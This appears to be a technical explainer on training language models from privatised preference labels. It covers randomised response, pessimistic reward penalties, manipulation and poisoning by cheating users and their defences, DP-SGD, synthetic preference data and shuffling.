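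Pessimistic scores can also mislead if the developer measures uncertainty about absolute rewards, because only the differences between rewards matter. Members of an ensemble can give the same response different scores merely because each adds a different constant. *RewardUQ* (2026) handles this by training every member to keep its rewards centred on zero.

### Do uncertainty penalties work?

In an early test in 2024, Yang and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the "gold" standard to label pairs of answers. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on those labels, then fitted a Laplace approximation over its low-rank adapters, which gave every answer a mean reward and a variance.

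A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. This let Yang and colleagues estimate the result of best-of-n selection for any n up to 12,500. They measured how far selection moves the output from the starting model with the formula

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which later work showed to be an upper bound. It gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

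Without a penalty, the small model's score kept rising with n, but the gold score eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave better gold scores. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance may have done slightly better at small n. An ensemble of reward models beat a single one by a wide margin, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

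These results support pessimism in general, but the labels had no privacy noise and the reward model was tiny by current standards. Yang and colleagues also had to choose the size of the penalty and tried a range of values.

Later comparisons are less decisive about which method to use. *RewardUQ* compared a dropout method, a Bayesian last layer and two kinds of ensemble on models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on UltraFeedback. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Starting from such a model also helps a developer with privatised labels, because less then has to be learned from those noisy labels. *RewardUQ* didn't test whether better uncertainty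 estimates produce better language models.

Pan and colleagues proposed fixing the problem in their GRPO example by giving less weight to answers with uncertain rewards. On the half of the test answers with the most certain scores, their reward model predicted ratings better than the alternatives did, though on one dataset R² rose only from 0.527 to 0.543. They left broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. Their method learns from numerical ratings, so it would need changes to use flipped comparisons.

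Some methods are pessimistic without an explicit penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that using the paper's regulariser with a linear reward model is equivalent to optimising against the worst reward model in a confidence set.

### A guarantee for locally private labels

Wu and colleagues combine pessimism with randomised response. Their algorithm for a fixed dataset has four steps:

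1. Each user's device flips the preference label with the published probability.
2. The developer fits a reward model by maximising the noise-aware likelihood.
3. The developer subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of every answer.
4. The developer applies the exact solution for the KL penalty to the reduced rewards.

The penalty in step 3 is larger for answers about which the data provide little information. Wu and colleagues measure this by taking pairs of candidate reward models that nearly agree on the starting model's usual answers and finding how much they could still disagree on the answer in question. The penalty is also proportional to 1/(2s − 1), so it is about twice as large at ε = 1 as with clean labels, and 20 times as large at ε = 0.1.

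They judge the resulting language model by its policy gap. This is how far it falls short of the best possible value of average true reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. With high probability, the gap is at most of the order of

(e^B × D² ÷ β) × log|H| ÷ [(2s − 1)²n].

Here rewards lie between 0 and B, |H| is the number of candidate reward models, and D² measures how well the starting model's answers cover those the best language model would write. For ε up to 1, the gap shrinks like 1/((e^ε − 1)²n).

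Zhou and colleagues' earlier bound, which ignores the KL penalty when judging the result, shrinks only like 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). Including the penalty gives a faster rate because a small error in the rewards moves the language model only slightly away from its best setting, and the penalised objective changes little near that setting. For example, if a language model should write two answers equally often and β = 1, overstating the reward gap by 0.4 lowers the penalised objective by about 0.02, while overstating it by 0.2 lowers it by about 0.005. The loss grows with the square of the reward error, and the squared error shrinks like 1/n.

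Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case once n is large. Their lower bound depends on n, β and, for small ε, the privacy budget in the same way. It also grows with C, the largest factor by which the best language model raises any answer's probability. If the starting model writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 tries and the best model writes it half the time, C is at least 500. Pessimism can't remove the dependence on C, because comparisons between mediocre answers contain little information about an excellent answer that nobody saw.

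The coverage assumption is therefore essential. The constant is also too large to use for planning, as with the earlier bounds for general reward models. If rewards span a range of 10, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, e^B is about 22,000.

Collecting new comparisons during training removes the need for good coverage at the start. In the online version, the current language model writes one answer and an exploratory model writes the other. The exploratory model is optimistic instead of pessimistic, so it favours answers whose rewards are uncertain. Users' choices between the two answers then fill the gaps in the data. Over T rounds, the exploratory model's total shortfall grows only like log T/(2s − 1)², so the average shortfall per round soon becomes small. But nobody knows how to compute the exploration step efficiently for large reward models, and Wu and colleagues didn't run this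 version.

They did test the version for a fixed dataset, with a language model of 1 billion parameters and 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic-HH.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.8% |
| Private method, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Private method, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Private method, ε = 2 | 60.7% |
| DPO without privacy | 70.4% |

The failure at ε = 0.1 is unsurprising, since these labels contain less information than 100 clean ones. The small gain at ε = 0.5 could be chance, because each win rate is uncertain by about 1 point with about 2,300 test comparisons. The method clearly helps at ε = 2.

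The gap with DPO is harder to explain. At ε = 2 the labels should be about as informative as 20,000 clean ones, and losing half the data would not normally lower the result by 10 points. The private models also used a different training method, with only 500 updates on short answers. Wu and colleagues do not report a run of the same method on clean labels, which would show how much of the loss is due to privacy, or a run on the noisy labels without correction, which would show how much the correction recovers.

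### Adding noise to the scores

Adding noise when selecting answers can also help, because it stops selection from always choosing the answer with the most overestimated reward. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add Gumbel noise to each score in best-of-n selection and then pick the highest. The chance of picking an answer with reward r is then proportional to e^(r/noise scale). For large n, the result is exactly the language model that a KL penalty would produce, with the noise scale in place of β.

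It also gives differential privacy. If one person's data can change any score by at most h, a noise scale of 2h/ε makes each selected answer ε-differentially private. Too much noise wastes the information in the scores, while too little allows over-optimisation, and Jain and colleagues find that the best scale is

typical error of the reward model ÷ √(coverage coefficient).

The coverage coefficient is larger when the target language model favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. In Jain and colleagues' example, h is 0.1, the typical error is 0.35 and the coefficient is 2. The best noise scale is then 0.25, which gives ε = 0.8. For any ε above this, privacy requires no more noise than good selection already does. The developer can't check this, because the coverage coefficient is unknown in practice. They therefore offer a second method, which sets the privacy noise and the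 regularisation separately.

They tested selection from 4,096 answers to primary-school maths problems. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the starting model.

| Reward model | Plain best-of-n | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Oasst (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.2% | +0.3% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | −1.9% | +1.2% |
| Llama (3 billion) | +7.6% | +6.9% |
| Armo (7 billion) | +6.5% | +5.8% |

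Noise prevents the damage that the two weaker reward models would do, and costs a little with the stronger ones.

This protects the people in the training data from someone who studies the app's answers, but not from the developer, who already holds their labels and adds the noise only after training on them. Each answer also uses up more of the privacy budget, and Jain and colleagues' test with many questions allowed a total ε of 50, which is almost no formal protection. If users' phones randomise the labels instead, the guarantee for each label holds however many answers the app gives. Selection noise could still help hide the training prompts and answers from outsiders, since randomised response doesn't cover those.

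The formula for the best noise scale also suggests that, after training on privatised labels, the penalty β should grow in proportion to the reward model's error. If most of that error comes from having too few labels, β should be about 2.2 times as large at ε = 1 as with clean labels. Naive training has nearly the same effect on weak preferences by accident, which may be one reason it does less harm than its shrunken rewards suggest.

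But this accidental caution doesn't fade as the dataset grows and the reward model improves. It already did more harm than good in Jiang and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.5, where both methods used the same β and GPT-4.1 usually judged the corrected model's answers better. With corrected rewards, the developer can choose a larger β when labels are scarce and lower it as more arrive.

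## What if labels are also wrong for other reasons, or some users cheat?

The corrected losses undo only the flips that phones make at the published rate. If people also tap the wrong answer, answer without reading or send false reports, the correction leaves those errors in the labels and can make some of them worse.

### Careless answers shrink the rewards again

Suppose one user in five taps at random. Half of those taps happen to be right, so 10% of the labels are wrong before the phones randomise anything. If a share η of the labels is wrong in this way, the share of phones that report A satisfies

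p̃ − ½ = (2s − 1)(1 − 2η)(p − ½).

The correction removes the factor 2s − 1 but leaves the factor 1 − 2η, which comes from the other errors. With η = 10%, a preference of 80% looks like 74%, and the estimated reward gap is 1.05 instead of 1.39. No estimated gap can exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 2.2 here, however many labels the developer collects.

| True gap | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
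|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 |

These figures are the same for every ε. A developer who trained on the users' actual taps would get the same shrunken gaps, so randomising the labels doesn't cause this bias.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the ratings that the same person gave to two items with similar prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 pairs were. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because in 392 of those pairs one prompt really was more harmful. In the 281 pairs with equivalent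 prompts, 29% had ratings that differed by more than 15 points.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind.

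These percentages are not flip rates, because someone who rates a reply at 80 and later at 60 would still choose it both times over a reply they rate at 30. Most preference datasets don't include repeated answers from the same person to the same question, so researchers can't estimate η directly from them.

The errors in PluriHarms also tended to go in one direction. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random flips pull a majority towards 50% but can't reverse it, so a correction that assumes a single flip rate wouldn't fix errors like these. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues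 leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### Can the developer estimate the extra errors?

We can't estimate η from a single pair of answers, because a corrected share of 74% could come from either careful users with a 74% preference or careless users with an 80% preference. We can estimate it from many pairs if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under that model, a far better answer should win almost every time, so if such answers win only 90% of the time, about 10% of the labels are wrong.

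In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) estimated the flip rate together with the scale of the rewards for 3,504 judgements by scientists comparing pairs of crystals. They found that about 5% of the labels were reversed. They estimated the rate on comparisons held out from training, because their reward network fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly, which made those labels look cleaner than they were.

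The estimate also relies on fewer than half of the labels being wrong. Reversing every label and every reward gives an equally good fit, so the data alone can't show whether users are choosing carefully or always tapping the worse answer.

For privatised labels, the developer would put the total flip rate f into the noise-aware likelihood, where 1 − 2f = (2s − 1)(1 − 2η), and estimate η. Estimating η takes far more data from privatised labels than from true ones. Suppose the app includes some test comparisons in which one answer is plainly broken, and users tap the wrong one 5% of the time. With 1,000 true labels, the standard error of the estimate is 0.7 percentage points. With 1,000 privatised labels at ε = 1, it is 3.1 points, and reducing it to 0.7 would take about 20,000 labels. The estimate may also not apply to harder comparisons, where people may be more or less careful.

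Picking out individual bad labels is harder still. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well a developer can do this, even knowing the true reward gap. If the developer thinks a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. If the developer sees only a privatised label at ε = 1, the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 27% for any gap, because the phone itself flips 27% of labels.

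Some researchers instead estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that can detect when an annotator always answers backwards and then reverse that annotator's labels. But this method needs many labels from each person, and a user who wants to protect her overall opinion should send only one or a few.

A developer could also use a loss that gives less weight to any label to which the model assigns a low probability, whatever the cause of the error. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often its answers beat those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels.

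| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Debiased loss, given the true rate | Their method (RW-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

A flip rate of 30% corresponds to ε ≈ 0.85. RW-DPO doesn't use the flip rate, but it did better than the debiased loss. It isn't clear that it did so by finding the flips, because it flagged only about 30% of them, at least half of its flags were wrong, and it also beat clean-label DPO when no labels had been flipped. Training ran for two epochs, which may have hurt the debiased loss, since its errors no longer cancel exactly on a second pass. The language-model test didn't include the noise-aware loss, which also discounts implausible labels.

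### Errors that depend on the prompt

People probably make more mistakes when the answers are long or hard to follow. Suppose 80% of users prefer the better answer at any length, but users give the wrong label 25% of the time for long answers and never for short ones. After correcting for the noise the phones add, the estimated reward gap is 1.39 for short answers and 0.62 for long ones. The reward model would then steer the language model less than half as strongly on long answers, and no single value of β could correct the strength for both lengths.

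Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduce FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison. A small logistic model predicts the rate from the two answers' lengths, how improbable they are under the language model, and their implicit rewards. The noise-aware likelihood uses this predicted rate, and training alternates between updating the language model and the flip model. To use FA-DPO on privatised labels, the developer would combine the predicted rate with the published flip rate, as in the formula for f.

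The method's two theorems don't cover a developer who has to learn both the preferences and the flip rates from the same labels. One theorem shows that the loss leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and the other shows that the flip rates converge if the preferences are already right.

In simulations with a 1-billion-parameter model and 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO reached a reward accuracy of 71%, against 52% for DPO and 48% for the debiased loss. But these flips were much easier to learn than careless human mistakes, because the simulation flipped every comparison whose predicted flip probability was above a threshold, and that probability closely followed the answers' length. On the original labels, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68% to 73% but left the win rate unchanged at 67%.

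### Users who skip the randomiser

Suppose a campaign group wants the assistant to favour answer A on abortion. Its members could tap A and let their phones randomise the label, like everyone else, or they could modify the app so that it always sends A. The developer can't tell the modified app's reports from honest ones, and the correction gives the group extra influence.

Suppose 5% of users in a large, evenly split population join the campaign. If they tap A and let the phone randomise their labels, the corrected share for A rises to 52.5%, the same as with true labels. If they skip the randomiser, 52.5% of reports are for A, and the correction multiplies the 2.5-point excess over 50% by 1/(2s − 1).

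| Privacy budget ε | Multiplier | Corrected share for A if 5% skip the randomiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 53% |

At ε = 0.1, 5% of users can make an even split look unanimous by cheating, while at ε = 1 it would take 46%.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, show that a cleverer protocol can't avoid this. If each report must be nearly independent of the user's true answer, even a large change in opinion changes the reports only slightly. The developer has to react strongly to small changes in the reports, and a few cheats can produce those. For estimating a share from n users of whom m cheat, the error of randomised response is of the order of

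1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

They prove that no local protocol in which each user sends a single message can do better. The first term of the error is the usual noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second depends on the fraction of users who cheat, and more data doesn't reduce it if that fraction stays the same. With a million users split evenly between two answers, 1,000 cheats shift the estimate by as much as its standard error. If users pick a favourite from many answers instead of two, the possible distortion grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

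The noise-aware loss gives less weight to reports that contradict a confident model, which should help against a few absurd reports. It will help less on questions where opinion is closely divided, and a campaign would probably target those questions.

### Why it matters when the label is changed

Labels can be wrong before the phone randomises them, because users tap carelessly or lie, or be corrupted afterwards by a modified app or an intruder in the developer's database. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, compare the two cases for the linear reward model. Their adversary can look at all the labels and change any share α of them. The developer uses the debiased loss in both cases and doesn't need to know which one applies.

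Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error in the estimated weights is at most

- √α/γ + (c/γ)√(d/n) if the adversary acts before randomisation
- c√α/γ + (c/γ)√(d/n) if the adversary acts afterwards.

Here c = 1/(2s − 1) is the multiplier in the table above, and γ is again the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space well, α and a factor for the quality of the coverage replace √α in both bounds. The privacy noise in the second term is the same in both cases and vanishes as n grows, but the first term remains.

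The extra c arises because the correction enlarges any tampering that happens after the random flips, whereas for earlier tampering it only undoes the weakening caused by the flips. If a report of A is coded as 1 and a report of B as 0, the debiased loss at ε = 1 in effect turns these into 1.58 and −0.58. An adversary who changes a report from B to A therefore moves the corrected label by 2.16, which is c. If the adversary changes the user's tap instead, the phone still flips 27% of the altered labels, so the average report moves by only 0.46. The correction multiplies this by 2.16, so the average corrected label moves by exactly 1.

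These are upper bounds. Zhou, Wu and Orabona think the factor c is unavoidable when coverage is good, because it is known to be unavoidable when estimating an average. They suspect that a better analysis could reduce it to √c when coverage is not good.

They also tested the order on GPT2-large, a small language model, with 1,697 synthetic comparisons between risky and cautious financial advice. A larger model judged the answers against those written before preference training. With 10% of the labels corrupted, corrected DPO won as follows, averaged over five seeds:

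| ε | Corrupted before randomisation | Corrupted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The difference at ε = 1 could be chance, since results varied by about 5 points between seeds, but the difference at ε = 0.5 is clearer. The labels corrupted in this test were random rather than the most damaging ones, so a determined attacker might do more harm. The win rates are also a rough measure of what the model learned from the labels. Without corruption, corrected DPO won 59% even at ε = 0.1, where the whole training set contained about as much information as four clean labels.

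### Catching cheats and stopping them

Survey researchers encountered a milder form of cheating long ago, in which some respondents give the safe answer whatever the spinner shows. Randomised response removes evasive answers only partly, according to Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024) in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*. Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, introduced a way to detect such cheating by randomly splitting the sample into two groups with different randomisation probabilities. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* used this method to ask triathletes about doping, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

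A developer could do the same by setting half of the phones to ε = 1 and half to ε = 2. If a share μ of users always sends A and a share p of the others prefers A, then

p̃ − ½ = μ/2 + (1 − μ)(2s − 1)(p − ½).

This is a straight line in 2s − 1, so two groups are enough to find its slope and intercept. Suppose 10% of users always send A and 60% of the rest prefer A. Warner's correction gives 70% in the first group and 66% in the second, whereas the two figures would match if every user were honest. Solving for the line recovers the 10% and the 60%. The estimate is noisy, though, and with 10,000 users on one pair, the standard error of μ is about 4 percentage points.

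The method detects people who protect themselves out of habit, but an organised attacker can defeat it. Cheats who know their phone's ε can send A just often enough in each group to keep the two corrected shares equal. The method also misses cheats who are evenly split between A and B, because they only flatten the line, as careless users do.

Stopping cheats from skipping the randomiser is more reliable. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which the device proves it is running the approved code. *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (2021) has the collector check that each user ran the agreed randomiser. A cheat can still lie about her choice, but her lie counts no more than it would if labels weren't randomised. Cheu and colleagues also recommend combining or shuffling people's data with cryptographic methods,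 which are much harder to manipulate.

Other defences try to repair the estimates afterwards. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites several, including LDPGuard and LDPRecover. They can't restore accuracy in general, because a situation with an attack can produce reports indistinguishable from those in another situation without one. Cheu and colleagues' proof relies on such pairs.

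None of this prevents someone from opening thousands of accounts, each running the approved app. Checking identities would help, but people who don't trust the developer with a preference label may not want to prove who they are.

### When users want different things

Some labels that look wrong reflect a real difference of opinion. Okabe and colleagues had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs and compared their choices with a numerical score. If the experts had differed from the score only through independent mistakes, they would often have disagreed with each other too. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed less than this predicts, so the experts shared a standard that the score did not measure.

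A single reward model can hide such a standard if only a minority holds it. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A in a group that makes up 70% of users, but only 20% prefer it in the group that makes up the other 30%. Overall, 69% of users prefer A. The reward gap between A and the other answer is 2.20 in the first group and −1.39 in the second, but 0.80 when the groups are pooled. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the trained model writes A 83% of the time for everyone, including the group that mostly prefers the other answer. Correcting the flips more accurately or collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 69% more precise.

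Training a separate reward for each group requires enough labels from every group. To estimate the smaller group's share with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the developer needs about 180 true labels from that group, or 1,200 privatised ones at ε = 1. If the group makes up 5% of users instead of 30%, and the developer samples users at random, the developer needs to collect about 24,000 privatised labels in total. For a full linear reward model, each group has its own error term c√(d/n), where n is the number of labels from that group. Ten equal groups therefore need ten times as many labels as one pooled model for the same error, and at ε = 1 they need at least 47 times as many as a pooled model trained on true labels.

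Pooling is therefore better for small groups whose members don't differ much from everyone else. With 100 members at ε = 1, a separate estimate of a group's share has a standard error of about 11 points, so the overall average is a better guess unless the group differs from it by more than that. With true labels, the threshold would be about 5 points. Pooling also makes sense where people have no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues warn against building personal reward models before checking that there is something to personalise.

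A Bayesian model can pull each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly for groups with less data. Privacy noise strengthens this pull. Suppose 60% of all users prefer A, groups typically differ from this by 10 points, and in one group of 100 people the true share is 40%. With true labels, the group's estimate would be about 44% on average. With privatised labels at ε = 1, it would be 51%, so the developer would typically conclude that the group slightly prefers A when most of its members prefer B. For a group of 1,000, the estimate from privatised labels would be 42%. Privacy noise therefore mainly distorts the estimates for small groups with unusual views, who may also have the most reason to want privacy.

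All this assumes that the developer knows which group each user belongs to. If membership is itself sensitive, phones can randomise it too. With two groups of equal size, and ε = 1 for both the label and the group membership, the observed difference between the groups is multiplied by 0.46 twice, leaving about 21% of its true size. Detecting it then takes about 22 times as many users as with true data.

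If nobody knows the groups in advance, binary choices may not reveal them. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise comparisons can't identify the hidden mix of preferences among annotators, and rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if each user sends one label and half of the labels favour A, the population could consist of two opposed camps or of people who don't care. Researchers have studied how to cluster users when a trusted curator adds the noise, but apparently not when users' phones randomise the labels.

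Training a reward model for one person on her reports conflicts with the privacy guarantee, because reports that revealed her particular preferences to the developer would not be protecting her. But her phone still has her true labels. It could download a shared reward model trained on everyone's privatised labels, adjust it to her choices, and use it to pick among the assistant's answers, without sending the adjusted model or the pick to the developer.

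## When would another way of protecting preferences work better?

When phones flip the labels, users need to trust only their phones, but the flips hide just the labels. If users trust the developer to add the noise instead, it can often be much smaller and can protect their prompts too. If they trust only an independent company to shuffle the reports, they can get part of that benefit.

| Method | Whom users must trust | What it hides | What limits its accuracy |
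|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Their own device | The label, even from the developer | Flipped labels |
| Randomised response with shuffling | Their device and an independent shuffler | The label, more strongly | Few people answer the same question |
| Secure aggregation with noise | Servers that don't all collude, and other users' devices | One person's share of a total | Noise in the total |
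| Noisy training (DP-SGD) | The developer | The whole comparison, from outsiders | Noise in every weight |
| Private synthetic data | The developer | The whole comparison, from outsiders | The model that writes the answers |

### Adding noise during training

The standard method for a trusted developer is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. The developer holds the true labels and repeats three steps:

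1. Pick a random batch of comparisons and calculate the gradient for each one.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
3. Average the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and update the model.

The second step limits how much one comparison can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. All the comparisons in the batch share the same noise, whereas randomised response adds noise to each label separately.

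In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Young Hyun Cho and Will Wei Sun apply DP-SGD only to the reward model. The app then uses the private reward model to pick the best of several answers from an unchanged language model, without using any more of the privacy budget.

Training the language model itself with DP-SGD is harder than training a linear reward model. A DPO gradient depends on how fast the log-probability of an answer changes with the weights, and that rate has no upper limit. The second step, which clips gradients to a maximum length C, therefore shortens many of them and distorts the update. The gradient of a linear reward model can't be longer than 2L, where L is the limit on the length of the feature vector, so clipping at C = 2L changes nothing.

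Cho and Sun froze the language model Gemma-2B-IT and trained a linear layer with 2,049 weights on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often each method scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on 8,000 held-out pairs. For the two methods that train the language model, the score is the probability the model gives to the answer.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
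| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private training of the language model | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Cho and Sun don't report the accuracy of the same reward model without privacy, so it is unclear how much the noise lowers it. Accuracy rises by less than one point when ε goes from 0.5 to 2, and they suggest that the frozen features limit it. Non-private DPO reached 64.8% on this dataset in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but with a larger model and five times as many comparisons. The other two methods in the table also trained 102,400 weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to each of them.

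In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty, private DPO produced a model worse than the starting one in all 30 runs, while the private reward model did so in two. With a weaker penalty, both methods improved on the starting model by the same amount. With 100 comparisons and the strong penalty, the private reward model also produced a model worse than the starting one in 26 of 30 runs.

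### The same ε is a different promise

At ε = 0.5, DP-SGD limits only what an outsider can learn from the trained model, while randomised response also limits what the developer can learn.

Each randomised label changes the developer's odds by the full factor of e^0.5, or 1.65. Under DP-SGD, that factor is only a worst case, apart from the slack δ, and an outsider who studies a model trained on 32,000 comparisons will usually learn much less about any one of them. Cho and Sun's guarantee covers the prompt and both answers as well as the label.

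Ghazi and colleagues point out that some well-known DP-SGD results define neighbouring datasets as differing by the presence of one record, whereas label privacy defines them as differing in one label. Changing a label amounts to removing a record and adding one with the new label, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition can be as weak as 2ε under the second.

Jiang and colleagues' corrected training reached 59.4% on the same dataset at ε = 0.5, close to Cho and Sun's 58.9%. But the two figures were obtained under different protections, so we can't use them to rank the methods.

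### Publishing synthetic comparisons instead

A trusted developer can also use the private data to label new comparisons, and then train on those. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, call their version DPPrefSyn. It works in three steps:

1. A public model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The developer subtracts the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's, privately reduces the result to 20 numbers, and privately sorts the comparisons into five groups with similar tastes.
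2. The developer trains a linear reward model for each group with DP-SGD.
3. A language model writes five answers to each public prompt. The developer picks one of the groups at random, in proportion to its size, and uses its reward model to label the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. If their scores are too close, the developer discards the pair.

The guarantee covers the whole private comparison, and the synthetic dataset contains only public prompts and newly written answers. If a user asked about her own abortion, her question would not appear in the dataset. The developer can train any number of models on the synthetic data without using more of the privacy budget. But the developer still reads the original question, so the user has to trust the developer with it.

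Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on the synthetic data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred answers in the Anthropic-HH test set. At ε = 2, GPT-4o chose the model's answers 56.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% when the model was trained on the real comparisons with DP-SGD and 38.7% when it was trained on them without privacy.

The synthetic data did better even than real data with no privacy noise, so something other than noise must explain that gap. Most of the gain came before preference training began. Fine-tuning on the chosen synthetic answers alone gave 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points. With real data and no privacy, fine-tuning gave 32.0% and DPO added 6.7 points. LLaMA-7B-chat wrote the synthetic answers, which Gao and Yang say were better examples to learn from.

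They also report that DPPrefSyn still outperforms the other methods when they all use the same answer generator. But the choice of generator matters a lot. When they trained Qwen-3-4B on another dataset at ε = 4, synthetic answers from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct gave a win rate of 86.5%, and those from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 51.7%. DP-SGD on the real data gave 54.9%.

The synthetic data also protected better against an attacker trying to tell which comparisons were in the private dataset. In the Qwen-3-4B test at ε = 4, the attacker ranked a real training comparison above an unused one 70% of the time after DP-SGD and 51% of the time after DPPrefSyn.

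A developer could run the third step with a reward model trained on flipped labels. This would protect the labels from the developer, but outsiders might still learn something about the prompts, because the reward model would have trained on them without noise.

### Shuffling the reports

Suppose 10,000 users answer the same stock question about abortion and their phones randomise the answers at ε = 1. Each phone encrypts its report so that only the developer can read it, and sends it to an independent company, the shuffler. The shuffler removes the names, mixes the reports and passes them on. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Shuffle Differential Privacy* (2024) describes users in this arrangement as trusting the shuffler but not the analyst.

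The developer now learns only how many reports were for A. Randomised response at ε = 1 is equivalent to sending the true choice 46% of the time and the result of a fair coin toss the other 54%. About 5,400 of the 10,000 reports are therefore coin tosses, and the number of As among them typically differs from its average by about 37. Even a developer who knew everyone else's true choice would struggle to detect one woman's vote in that total.

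Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, turn this idea into a guarantee. If n phones each randomise at ε, the shuffled reports satisfy differential privacy with slack δ and a budget of at most

log[1 + (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) × (8√(e^ε × log(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε/n)],

provided n is large enough. With δ set to one in a million, the formula gives:

| Users answering the question | ε on the phone | ε after shuffling |
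|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.53 |

These figures are conservative. *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) gives a sharper formula that lowers the first figure to 0.18. An error in the formula's proof affects some randomisers, but not randomised response with two answers. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) explains that the exact value is hard to compute in general. For two answers, a normal approximation gives about 0.035.

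The last row of the table is the most useful for accuracy. For a 70% preference, the developer needs only 1.1 randomised labels to replace a clean one at ε = 4, compared with 5.4 at ε = 1. After shuffling, the guarantee is still stronger than that of an unshuffled report at ε = 1, apart from the slack. But if the shuffler secretly works with the developer, each user has only the protection of ε = 4. A cautious user might prefer to keep ε = 1 on the phone and treat the shuffler as extra protection.

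Shuffling protects a user less when the developer controls many of the other accounts. If it controls 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts, her report is hidden among only 1,000. The shuffler also has to remove network addresses and arrival times, and wait for enough reports to come in before forwarding them.

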